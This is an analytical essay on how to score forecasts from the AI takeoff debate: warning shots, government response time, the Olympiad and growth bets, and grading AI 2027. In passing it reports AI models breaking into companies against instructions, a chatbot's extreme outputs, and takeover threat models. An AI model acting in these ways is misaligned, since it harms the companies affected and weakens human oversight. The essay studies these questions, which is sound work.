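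The major level is harder to score. The Hugging Face break-in got a great deal of news coverage, but Shah's description includes "lots of damage" as well as "huge news", and his examples are an explosion and the torture of a rival company's employees. Most readers would say that nothing comparable has happened. But a generous scorer could count the prediction as a success, and an impatient one could already count it as a failure.

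| Reading | Minor (95%) | Moderate (90%) | Major (60%) | Takeover attempt (20%) | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose, later levels still open | Happened | Happened | Open | Open | 0.006 |
| Loose, and huge news is enough | Happened | Happened | Happened | Open | 0.058 |
| Loose, all four closed in October 2026 | Happened | Happened | Failed | Failed | 0.103 |
| Strict, all four still open | Open | Open | Open | Open | None |
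| Strict, all four closed in October 2026 | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed | 0.528 |

The same four probabilities score almost perfectly in the first row and twice as badly as answering 50% to everything in the last. The last row is unfair to Shah because he set no deadline, and closing the forecasts in October 2026 means treating every condition as met, including the one about systems that could take over the world. Without that assumption, a strict reader couldn't score any of the forecasts. The first row is the most reasonable, but its score of 0.006 is less impressive than it sounds because it covers two claims that aren't independent. Anything bad enough for the moderate level is also bad enough for the minor one.

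A low Brier score doesn't show that the slow view did well either, since that depends on what the other side expected. On the same forums, someone who leaned towards Kokotajlo's faster view of takeoff gave at least one significant warning shot a 75% chance, and said that a faster takeoff would mainly leave less time to react. If Shah's 95% represents the slow view, this 75% represents the fast view, and both refer to the same kind of event, then a warning shot would favor the slow view by only a third of a bit, while its absence would favor the fast view by 2.3 bits.

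Kokotajlo's original prediction, from 2020, was sharper. He wrote that there was a very narrow range of ability between AI that is too stupid to do damage that would scare people and AI that is too smart to fail if it tried to take over. Systems that break into companies but can't take over anything seem to fall inside that range, and the wider it turns out to be, the weaker his claim. But this depends on what counts as scaring people. He later agreed that if evil deeds in general were enough, the range wouldn't be narrow, just as it isn't among humans. He was counting only events that would convince half the sceptics, and by that standard the systems behind the July break-ins may still be too stupid.

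### An event, its recognition and the caution that follows

Much of this trouble comes from treating a warning shot as one thing. The claim that there will be warning shots contains three smaller claims, and a scorer can judge them separately:

- A harmful or alarming AI event short of catastrophe will happen.
- People will recognize it as a warning about worse to come.
- They will become more cautious because of it.

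Gwern's objection is strong against definitions that combine all three claims, because under those definitions only an event that worked as a warning can count. It has little force against the first claim alone. The second and third claims are about people, and a scorer can check them with surveys and records of what companies did.

*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* makes finer distinctions. To lead to effective action, an event must be likely to occur and must come early enough. It must also be vivid, sudden and unexpected, people must attribute it to AI, and it must turn them against further AI development. Finally, a workable policy must be ready. The first two requirements concern the event, and most of the others concern recognition and caution. A scorer shouldn't adopt the whole list, because the post assumes that the right response is to restrain AI development. Someone who thinks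 the right response is better security would count a reaction that improved security as a success, even if it didn't turn people against AI development.

The post's examples show that some of the three claims can hold without the others. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, a fuel supplier in the southeastern United States, damaged no equipment but caused fuel shortages and panic buying. A 2015 cyberattack that cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours was technically more sophisticated, but made little lasting impression outside the security community. Damage is therefore a poor guide to recognition, and a scorer who defines the event by a threshold of deaths or dollars shouldn't assume that people will notice an event that passes it.

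The prediction may be most likely to fail at attribution. If criminals used AI to design a pathogen, investigators might be unable to tell, since scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from and the pathogen might show no sign of AI's help. A campaigner for pausing AI has imagined a less exotic case, in which a misaligned system kills several thousand patients in intensive care. Hospitals would report the deaths separately, one blaming a power cut and another a software update. By the time investigators found the cause, many people would have settled on another explanation. A scorer would have to mark the prediction that a warning shot would occur as right and the prediction that people would recognize it as wrong. People could also recognize a warning that never occurred, as they will have done if they blame AI for the Minnesota attack and it later turns out to have played no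 part.

Gradual change can also keep people from recognizing a warning. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* gives the example of armed robots. Ukrainian forces captured a position with unmanned vehicles alone in April 2026, and newspapers covered such assaults as defense-industry news. This is a problem for the slow view, because the gradual development that is supposed to produce many small warnings may also accustom people to them. *Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that society may no longer be able to hear a warning as it once did, because political groups now get their news from very different sources.

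Sceptics' forecasts of their own reactions also suggest that AI disasters might not change their minds much. *What Convincing Warning Shot Could Help Prevent Extinction* draws on the Forecasting Research Institute's collaboration between sceptics and people concerned about AI. The median sceptic there expected to raise their estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from 0.10% to only 0.25% after a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or caused more than $10 billion in damage. Even those disasters might not be a warning shot by Kokotajlo's first definition, though the sceptics may have misjudged how they would react.

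Caution is easier to observe. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted external tests of its models' hacking ability and paused its riskier training for several weeks. Pauses set back companies in a race, so these count against the strongest version of Gwern's view, in which every near miss is dismissed as a joke or a bug. But OpenAI might have slowed down without any incident, because it had said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out that its next model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. A pause of a few weeks may also be too short to count, so the scoring rule needs a minimum length.

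Scorers also need a rule for which responses count as more cautious. When Anthropic reported the 2025 hacking campaign, it argued that the abilities that make its model useful to attackers also make it crucial for defense. A company that responds to an attack by building more capable defensive AI has taken the attack seriously, but someone who wants AI development to slow down would say it has learned the wrong lesson. Shah had thought that even a minor warning shot would cause a major increase in caution if people weren't already very cautious, while Kokotajlo had expected a moderate increase. Neither gave a number or described what a major increase would look like, so we can't use the July incidents to settle their disagreement.

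A scorer could ask both sides to forecast the three claims in order, each assuming the one before it came true. The event might count if an AI system acting against its developer's instructions causes a death or a loss of at least $10 million by the end of 2028. Recognition could mean that, within six months, most of a panel of sceptics chosen in advance say the event raised their estimate of the danger. Caution could require at least two of the five largest developers to delay a release or stop a training run for three months and name the event as a reason. The probabilities below are invented.

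| | Slow-takeoff author | Fast-takeoff author |
|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 90% | 75% |
| The panel recognizes it, if it happens | 70% | 30% |
| Developers become more cautious, if the panel recognizes it | 60% | 30% |
| All three | 38% | 7% |

If the event happens, the slow-takeoff author gains 0.3 bits. If the panel then dismisses it, the fast-takeoff author gains 1.2 bits and finishes about 0.9 ahead, even though the warning shot the slow-takeoff author predicted did occur. If the panel recognizes the event but developers carry on as before, the slow-takeoff author finishes 0.7 bits ahead. These two authors disagree mostly about how people will react, and a scorer who recorded only the event would miss that disagreement.

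The slow-takeoff author was 90% sure of the event but gave only 38% to the whole sequence. A writer who says "there will be warning shots" and then plans on the world becoming more careful is relying on the whole sequence, usually without saying so. Readers who infer probabilities from such an essay should therefore give a separate one for each of the three claims.

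## Scoring the claim that governments will have time

The claim that governments will have time is harder to score than the one about warning shots because it depends on whether governments can act before AI becomes too dangerous, and nobody knows when that will be.

### What people wrote before 2023

In June 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. A commenter, apparently Barnett, predicted that policymakers who had seen large economic effects from AI would launch "massive efforts to regulate it". The commenter also expected at least a few warning shots, after which companies and governments would crack down, much as they had on nuclear energy. The commenter predicted that the rules would strongly affect how AI developed, but didn't promise that they would be good.

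One reply said that nearly everybody expected regulation, and that people disagreed about when it would come and whether it would work. A law against running dangerous code does little if nobody can tell dangerous code from safe code. Another reply, apparently Kokotajlo's, predicted that takeoff would come within about a decade and last a few years at most, so governments would do little by default and most of their rules would be irrelevant. It also estimated that, for people to have enough warning, a failed AI takeover would have to come something like two months or two years before a successful one, so that they could catch the plan, argue about it and regulate.

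In *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (2020), the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used Covid to argue that slow takeoff might not be much safer than fast takeoff unless institutions improve. Slow takeoff is supposed to let people learn from experience, act on warning signs and agree in time that there is a problem. In her view, the pandemic offered all three opportunities and most institutions wasted them. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment and build up testing while the virus spread in China, and most did neither.

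The most precise sceptical forecast is in *AGI Timelines in Governance* (December 2022), where simeon_c gave a 70% chance that national policy won't have strong positive effects if AGI arrives before 2030. In a footnote, simeon_c explained that "strong" means something like making labs cut their best models off from outside networks during training. simeon_c argued that politicians act only when their constituents care, and that a large enough shift in American opinion would probably take more than seven years.

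In *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, Barnett (2023) criticized AI safety writers for assuming that society would not respond to the danger. He cited President Biden's executive order on AI, the British government's AI safety summit, and a public statement in which leading scientists warned of extinction as evidence that it would. He gave a 60–90% chance that the United States would adopt safety rules before 2035 with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models, such as testing a model in a simulation or questioning it after altering its weights.

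In his 2022 comment, Barnett expected regulation to follow large economic effects, but he wrote in his 2023 essay that governments had begun to react while those effects were still tiny. He was right that governments would react but apparently wrong about what would prompt them, and a strict scorer would say that his condition of large economic effects hadn't yet been met. His later forecast has a deadline but gives a range of probabilities, so it has a range of scores. If the rules appear in time, the Brier score is 0.16 at 60% and 0.01 at 90%. If they don't, it is 0.36 at 60% and 0.81 at 90%.

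The forecasts by Barnett and simeon_c also don't contradict each other, and neither is about whether governments will have time. Suppose AGI arrives in 2029, no government has forced labs to isolate their models, and Congress passes rules on deception in 2033. Both forecasts would be correct, yet governments would have acted four years too late.

### Four claims in one phrase

"Governments will have time" can mean that governments will notice the danger, that they will act on it, that they will act before a dangerous system exists, or that what they do will be adequate. Each meaning needs its own resolution criterion, and the table gives one possible set.

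| Claim | Resolution criterion | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments notice | The United States, China and the EU have all signed a public statement that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm | Met in November 2023 |
| They act | A law with penalties, written for the most capable AI models, is in force where at least one of the five largest developers has its headquarters | Met in January 2026 |
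| They act in time | Such a law is in force before any AI system is able to kill a million people without human help | Open |
| The action is adequate | The law makes developers isolate their most capable models from outside networks during training | Not met |

The first criterion is easy to meet because signing a declaration requires little of a government. The US, China and the EU all signed one at the British summit. California's law on frontier AI meets the second, although it mainly requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

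The fourth criterion uses simeon_c's standard. An optimist could fairly object that isolating models is only one way to make them safer, and could use Barnett's requirements on deception instead. Either way, the standard for adequacy must be independent of the law being scored. Otherwise any law would count as adequate to somebody, and the scorer would again be asking only whether governments had acted.

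The criterion for acting also has to define which actions count, because a government that notices the power of AI may decide to build it faster. simeon_c gave an 80% chance that some governments would be in the race if AGI came after 2030, and advised against publicizing the risk partly because this might draw them in sooner. The United States reacted to the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 by speeding up. Within a year Congress had passed an act that put large sums into American education, and within two years the budget of the National Science Foundation had tripled.

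### Two intervals

"Enough time" is a comparison of two intervals that begin with the same event, the first clear alarm about AI.

- The response time, R, runs from the alarm until binding rules are in force.
- The danger time, D, runs from the alarm until the first AI system able to cause a catastrophe.

Governments had enough time if R is shorter than D. Shah made a similar comparison in his reply to Krakovna. He noted that most institutions had acted on Covid within about two months, from mid-January to mid-March 2020. He thought this was too slow for a virus but would be more than fast enough for AI in a slow takeoff, where he expected governments to have several years. But he doubted that AI would produce the kind of crisis that makes governments hurry.

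A scorer can measure R from public records, but nobody can score the full claim yet because D has no end date. No catastrophic system has appeared in the four years since 2022, so we know only that D is more than four years if the alarm was in 2022, or more than a few months if it was in 2026.

It will also be hard to tell when D ends. A system may be able to cause a catastrophe for months before anyone discovers this, and if it does cause one, there may be nobody left to record the date. The scorer therefore needs a stand-in, such as the test result on self-replicating AI that the Forecasting Research Institute asked sceptics about. A looser stand-in, such as OpenAI's warning of 7 August 2026 about its next model's hacking ability, could end D much earlier. If that warning counts, California's law was in time by seven months and the EU's enforcement powers by five days, while the White House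 accord described below was seven weeks late. Few people would equate hacking ability with the power to cause a catastrophe, but someone who had already decided that governments were too slow might favour that date.

Once both intervals have ended, the choice of alarm won't affect the verdict. Moving the alarm a year earlier adds a year to both R and D, so the verdict depends only on whether the rules or the dangerous system came first. Until then, anyone who wants a verdict has to guess from past response times whether governments will be quick enough, and those times depend largely on the choice of alarm.

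### How long the rules have taken

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, began in August 2026, more than five years later. But the proposal wasn't a response to an alarm about powerful AI, and lawmakers added the rules on general-purpose models during negotiations. If we measure from the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 instead, the response time depends on the milestone. The Act entered into force after 20 months, its duties on general-purpose models began to apply after 32, and the Commission could enforce them after 44. Companies had until August 2027, 56 months after the release, to bring older models into line.

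California was quicker. A state senator introduced the bill in January 2025, the governor signed it that September, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, about a year after it was introduced. But the governor had vetoed an earlier, stricter bill in September 2024, and the process took nearly two years if counted from that bill's introduction in February 2024.

The federal government has mostly used executive orders and voluntary agreements. Biden's October 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Trump's own order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The period was 90 days in earlier drafts.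 The order also provides for classified tests of AI models and a clearinghouse for AI cybersecurity, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026).

At the end of September 2026, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 (CNA (2026), in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). One aim of the controls is to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, as they did in the July break-ins.

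The table gives the timing of these steps relative to three possible alarms: the release of ChatGPT (30 November 2022), the scientists' statement on extinction (30 May 2023), and Anthropic's disclosure of break-ins by its models (30 July 2026).

| Measure | From ChatGPT | From the extinction statement | From the 2026 disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden signs his executive order, October 2023 | 11 months | 5 months | Already revoked |
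| EU duties on general-purpose models apply, August 2025 | 32 months | 26 months | Already in force |
| California's law takes effect, January 2026 | 37 months | 31 months | Already in force |
| EU enforcement powers begin, August 2026 | 44 months | 38 months | 3 days |
| White House and companies sign the accord, September 2026 | 46 months | 40 months | 2 months |
| Accord's minimum standards fall due, January 2027 | 50 months | 44 months | 6 months |

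The EU's date was already in the law before the break-ins, so the three days in the last column don't measure how quickly the EU responded. If a rule is older than the alarm, R is negative, and a scorer who ignores this will either credit governments with very fast responses or leave out the rules that best support the optimist. It is more sensible to record such rules as already in place and then ask whether they were adequate. California's law was in force throughout July 2026 and didn't prevent the break-ins.

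The table also omits measures that haven't happened, which makes governments look faster than they are. If the criterion is a binding federal law on the most capable models, none had passed by December 2026, 48 months after ChatGPT's release. The right entry is "more than 48 months", which an average of only the completed cases would leave out.

### How the verdict changes

A scorer could use past response times to judge whether governments would act quickly enough after the next alarm. The chance that rules arrive before a dangerous system depends on the response time, R years, and on the yearly chance, h, that such a system appears. If h is constant, as in the earlier accident example, the rules arrive first with probability (1 − h)^R. The values of h below are invented.

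| Response time | Based on | Rules come first if h is 10% | Rules come first if h is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | Break-in disclosure to accord | 98% | 94% |
| 12 months | California, bill to law in force | 90% | 70% |
| 44 months | ChatGPT to EU enforcement | 68% | 27% |
| 63 months | EU, proposal to enforcement | 58% | 15% |

Someone who thinks dangerous AI is a distant prospect would expect governments to respond in time under any of the four measurements, though only narrowly under the last. Someone who gives dangerous AI a 30% chance of arriving each year would be confident based on the first row and pessimistic based on the third, because the result depends on whether a voluntary agreement counts as a response and on which event the time is measured from.

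One reason to count the accord is that the companies have accepted deadlines and outside auditors, and a voluntary promise made in two months may do more good than a law that takes four years. But companies can abandon the accord whenever it becomes expensive, which would probably be when it mattered most. Scorers who count voluntary measures should at least wait until the companies have done what they promised. That moves the response time from two months to six or more, because the standards aren't due until the end of January.

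Delays and reversals cause similar problems. In 2024 a scorer could have recorded 11 months for the Biden order, the fastest binding response in the table, and Barnett had treated that order as a clear sign that society would take AI risk seriously. But the order was revoked in January 2025, so it no longer counts. California's 37 months could also come to describe a law that no longer applies, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state laws. Congress had not adopted it by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

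Measuring governments' response time from when they became alarmed would make them look even faster, because it leaves out the time they spent ignoring the warnings. For Covid, governments took two months to respond if we count from January 2020, but about seventeen years if we count from the SARS outbreak of 2003, which had already shown that a new coronavirus could spread between countries.

### What to fix in advance

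The scorer should settle these points in writing before looking up any dates:

- The alarm, defined by what happened and not by how anyone reacted. If several events qualify, the scorer should report a response time for each.
- The governments that count. For most purposes they are the ones with authority over the companies most likely to build a dangerous system, which makes a law in a country with no such company nearly irrelevant.
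- The stage that ends the response time. The date on which someone can enforce the rules is the safest choice, since duties without an enforcer are close to voluntary.
- A minimum life for the rules, such as two years, or the requirement that they still be in force when the dangerous system appears.
- The standard of adequacy, and who applies it.
- The stand-in for a system able to cause a catastrophe.

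Judging adequacy also requires a published text. In September 2026 a coalition asked the White House to release its framework for reviewing frontier models while Congress considered regulation (Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026)). Outsiders can't judge whether an unpublished framework is strong enough, so a scorer should record its adequacy as unknown, even if officials describe it as strict.

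These choices should apply equally to both sides. An optimist who accepts a voluntary accord as action should also accept a voluntary pause as evidence of how worried the companies were. Likewise, a pessimist who dismisses California's law because it covers only one state can't cite that state's 2024 veto as proof that governments fail.

### An optimist's reading and a pessimist's

An optimist can fairly say that governments noticed within a year of ChatGPT, much sooner than many people who worried about AI had expected. California and the EU had binding rules for the most capable models in force before AI had caused any disaster, and, by Barnett's account, governments had started to react before AI had done much to the economy. Governments also seem to improve with practice. A later review of Krakovna's essay judged that they generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original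 COVID virus. Six leading companies accepted outside audits two months after a disclosure that involved no deaths. If takeoff lasts many more years, governments have time to improve these first rules.

The same dates are also consistent with a pessimistic view. Four years after ChatGPT, the United States, home to most of the leading developers, had no binding national law on their most capable models. Its one binding order had lasted less than fifteen months, the government had cut its request for early access from 90 days to 30, and its latest agreement was voluntary. No rule in force came close to simeon_c's standard of isolating models during training. Binding rules had taken 37 months in California and 44 in the EU, both longer than the two years at the top of Kokotajlo's range. If the next alarm is the last one before a dangerous system, governments will have to move much faster than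 they have so far.

The dates favor the optimist on whether governments would notice and, less clearly, on whether they would act. So far they favor the pessimist on whether the action was adequate. They don't show whether it came in time, and the optimist and the pessimist disagree about that mainly because they expect different values of D. Their readings also imply different forecasts about the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported that Washington was considering giving the accord legal force. If a binding version took effect by the end of 2027, the response time from the July 2026 disclosure would be 17 months, which is within Kokotajlo's range.

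## Bets and public scorecards with written rules

Most of the claims above could be scored only because somebody else supplied a deadline and a criterion years later. A few people in the takeoff debate have written the scoring rules in advance, in bets and dated scenarios, and published the results.

### The Olympiad bet

When Christiano and Yudkowsky argued in 2021, they looked for a question they disagreed on that would resolve soon, and settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly six-problem contest for school students. Christiano published the terms in February 2022. He gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest would be able to win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave at least 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem at one of those contests, and he included a rule for deciding which problem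 was hardest. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this.

Yudkowsky and Christiano staked credibility on whether an AI would win gold. If one did, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08), or 1 bit, because he had given that outcome 16% and Christiano had given it 8%. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about 0.13 bits. Christiano invited Yudkowsky to commit to a figure above 16%, which would have raised the stakes for both. At 30%, the possible gains would have been 1.9 bits for Yudkowsky and 0.39 bits for Christiano. Yudkowsky gave no new figure, so Christiano treated his forecast as 16%.

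Neither man could expect to gain much. Christiano's expected gain was 0.04 bits if 8% was the right probability, and Yudkowsky's was 0.05 bits if 16% was right. Christiano at first advised readers who had trusted them equally to give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal, and Christiano 1.1 times the weight without one. A commenter thought factors of 1.05 and 1.005 were more sensible, because neither man had put much work into the question. Christiano moved his advice to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update very much.

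Christiano spelled out when he would concede in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad by*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold. The main conditions were:

- The software, the computers and the chosen settings must exist before 15 July 2025, and nobody may adjust the system after seeing the problems.
- The system gets four and a half hours for each day's problems.
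- Only fully correct answers count.
- A company can't make a hundred full attempts and report the one that won gold.
- Christiano will accept a company's own grading if it looks defensible.

However, Yudkowsky and Christiano used different deadlines. Yudkowsky's 2021 figure was the probability that the technical capability would exist "by end of 2025", while Christiano's 8% was for a system built before the contest in July. Christiano said he would probably have given 10% if companies could attempt the 2025 problems until December. Measured against 10%, Yudkowsky's gain from a gold medal falls from 1 bit to about 0.7 bits.

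In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that experimental language models had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. None solved the sixth, which was the hardest by Christiano's rule, so the event he had given a 4% chance did not happen in time. It happened a year later, when several AI systems got perfect scores, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a post by Ajeya Cotra.

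Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seems to have settled the bet in the thread where Christiano published its terms. One reader there called the result close to a win for Yudkowsky but not yet a win by the bet's standards, and another thought it met Yudkowsky's own wording. Traders on Manifold raised the probability to 93%, but their question could resolve only when Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged the result. A scorer can apply the terms without that acknowledgment. If the companies kept to the time limit and didn't change their systems after seeing the problems, Christiano lost by his own rule and Yudkowsky gained the bit.

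### How much the medal says about takeoff

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medal was weak evidence even about AI's mathematical ability. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team and rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems, rated five of the 2025 problems at 25 or below, which had happened only once before since 2000. He rated the sixth at 50, a level he calls brutal. In May, a Google system had already solved a problem rated 30, so the five solved problems were within reach of existing methods and the sixth was far beyond them. On this reading, the new systems mainly showed that they could write five proofs without a logical gap when allowed only one submission for each.

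With a more ordinary set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold, and Christiano would then have gained 0.13 bits. He had allowed for luck in 2022, when his main worry was that a fairly traditional theorem prover would get a year with easy problems and a low threshold for gold. He thought it very unlikely that a language model could solve the hard combinatorics problems, and in 2025 none did. But shortly before the contest he said that public progress in AI mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

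The bet is even weaker evidence about takeoff. One commenter took Yudkowsky's side for different reasons, and guessed that most people working in deep learning would go above 16%. Someone who expected fast, smooth progress followed by a slow takeoff might have said 30% and outscored Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits. The results also look fairly continuous. Google's systems solved four problems in 2024, two companies' systems solved five in 2025, and several systems solved all six in 2026. That is faster than Christiano expected, but it isn't the sudden jump that would distinguish Yudkowsky's view from his. Another reader complained of losing track of which underlying views the bet was supposed to test.

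Christiano didn't think one result could overturn a worldview, and said that events usually weaken one only modestly. He and Yudkowsky had also looked for something that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled before the end of the world. Christiano instead offered a bet on growth, giving a 25% chance that automation would make the economy grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He admitted that the bet was unsatisfying, since Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was ending.

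### The growth bet

In August 2026 five people agreed on a better version, with terms set out in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000, and Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $25,000 each, that US real GDP per person would rise by at least 15% within a year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll staked $40,000 and Andrew Ho $200,000 that it would not. The bettors on fast growth would win $4 for every $1 they staked.

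| Clause | Dispute it prevents |
|---|---|
| The figures come from one quarterly series of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis | Which statistics and which price adjustment to use |
| Output must be 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier | Whether a rebound from a recession counts |
| Only human beings count as population | Whether counting AI systems as people can lower output per person |
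| The first release showing enough growth settles the bet, and later revisions don't reopen it | Whether a correction years afterwards undoes a win |
| If a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the bureau's third estimate decides | Whether a rough early figure near the line is good enough |
| Payments rise with consumer prices | Whether the loser can pay in money that has lost its value |
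| Each bettor has a named opponent and a fixed sum | Who owes what to whom |
| A neutral arbiter rules on ambiguous cases, for instance if the series ends | Who decides when the rules run out |

The second clause prevents a rebound from a recession from deciding the bet. Suppose output per person falls from 100 to 88 in a deep recession, then recovers to 102 within a year. Growth over that year is 16%, but output is only 2% above its earlier peak, so the sceptics keep their money. Moll proposed this clause on the social network X the day after he first suggested the bet, and MacAskill posted the clause about human beings later the same day.

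Despite the bet's title, the rules don't require AI to have caused the growth. A boom from some other source would pay the fast-growth side, but nobody will have to argue about attribution, where forecasts of warning shots are most likely to break down. The bet is weaker because the bettors haven't yet chosen the arbiter, and because nobody has put money in escrow, so payment depends on reputation.

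A bet reveals less about the bettors' beliefs than two stated probabilities would. Staking $1 to win $4 breaks even at 20%, so MacAskill's side presumably thought the chance was above 20% and Moll's side thought it was below. A year of 15% growth would favor the fast-growth side by 3 bits if the two sides believed 40% and 5%, but by only 0.3 bits if they believed 22% and 18%. The fast-growth side would also collect its winnings in a much richer country, where an extra $40,000 may matter less, so its members may have needed more than 20% confidence to accept.

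The bet also does not distinguish slow takeoff from fast. Of the two invented growth paths used earlier to illustrate Christiano's doubling test, one counted as slow and the other as fast, but both include a year of at least 20% growth. MacAskill's side would win if the United States followed either path before 2034. If Yudkowsky is right that growth will stay ordinary until everybody dies, Moll's side would technically win.

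### Grading a story

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like*, published in August 2021, describes AI year by year up to 2026, with each year continuing from the last. He meant it as his best guess at a detailed future, but he was not confident of every part.

*Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions for the years 2022 to 2024 on correctness, from 0 to 2, and difficulty, from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient). It counts 19 as completely right. That share falls from seven of nine for 2022 to five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition. The full table is public, so readers can see that the totals contain a slip. The yearly rows add up to nine partly correct and seven wrong predictions, but the bottom line gives eight and six. The rows also imply an average correctness of 1.34, not the 1.43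 in the text.

Rating a prediction's difficulty afterwards is prone to hindsight bias, and the rating depends on whose expectations are the standard. Kokotajlo has recalled that people he knew at Anthropic and OpenAI in 2021 thought the essay seemed about right. If so, part of its success came from describing what a small, well-informed group already expected. The 54% hit rate also can't be converted into a score in bits, because the essay gave no probabilities and nobody wrote a rival story for the same years.

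Scott Alexander, who had worked with Kokotajlo on a later scenario, wrote of the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that "He got it all right". He then listed exceptions, such as the American limits on chip exports to China, which the essay had placed in mid-2024 but which came in 2022. Kokotajlo was harder on himself in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said he had overestimated how quickly companies would build chip factories, though his predictions were "insufficiently quantitative" to judge by how much. He also said he had basically missed on AI propaganda, which he had expected to split Americans into separate internets.

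Later in the interview he grew less sure. He said the effect of propaganda might be negligible, or exactly as big as he had predicted without anybody noticing. That may be true, but a forecaster could say the same about many failed predictions. The essay would have needed to specify a measure, such as the share of political posts written by AI, for anyone to tell which was right.

### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

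The later scenario, *AI 2027*, appeared in April 2025 and contains more numbers. It describes AI systems that automate coding and then AI research, leading to superintelligence in 2027. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group led by Kokotajlo that published it, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

They measured the pace of progress relative to the story, so that 100% means on schedule and 50% means half as fast. Their headline figure for 2025 was about 65%. Averaging within categories first gave between 58% and 66%, while the 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The gap arises because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. They preferred the category figures because computing power is less informative than direct measures of what AI can do.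 That reason is sensible, and the choice went against their own scenario, but they made it after seeing the data. Publishing the rule with the scenario would have removed any doubt about whether the results influenced the choice.

*Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), an outside assessment, found that progress was about one month behind the story at the end of September 2025, six months after the story was published. Events that the story had dated to August, four or five months after publication, had taken about six months to arrive. That is 67% to 83% of the predicted pace, which is closer to the other assessment than "one month behind" suggests.

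In August 2026 the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the figure to between 70% and 90%. It also changed the set of predictions, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025, leaving out one with too little data, and splitting another into two. Some of these changes were natural, since predictions with old deadlines are of little use for measuring the current pace, but a reader can't tell how much of the rise came from faster progress and how much from the new list. Reporting results for both lists would have shown this.

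Measuring pace is also weak because a story that comes true late gets a lower number but stays "on track", and its authors move the remaining dates. At 65% of the predicted speed, the story's 2027 takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Pace scoring allows for reality "veering off" in another direction, but nobody has written down what would count as veering off, so the method can currently show that the scenario is slow but not that it is wrong.

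### The letter and the spirit of a sentence

Much of *AI 2027* is prose, which the graders had to interpret. It predicted that coding systems in 2025 would act like employees and take instructions through workplace chat programs such as Slack. The systems did work more independently, but few people seemed to instruct them through such programs. The authors ruled that "the spirit of the prediction is correct". Most readers would probably agree, since the chat programs were an illustration, but the authors themselves decided which part of their prediction was the illustration.

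They were more careful with a second case. The scenario had predicted that by late 2025 ordinary use would no longer produce incidents as extreme as Bing's Sydney. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, called itself MechaHitler. A footnote in the scenario excluded behavior that users had deliberately encouraged, but users had encouraged only some of Grok's behavior, so the authors called the case unclear. The footnote was a good rule, but it didn't cover incidents with more than one cause.

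A third problem came from an error in the scenario's graph of how METR's measure of AI coding ability would grow. METR measures the length of coding task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace the authors' model predicted, but only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph. The authors reported both figures. A scorer grading what readers could see in April 2025 should use 0.66, while one who wants to know how well the model works has reason to prefer 1.04.

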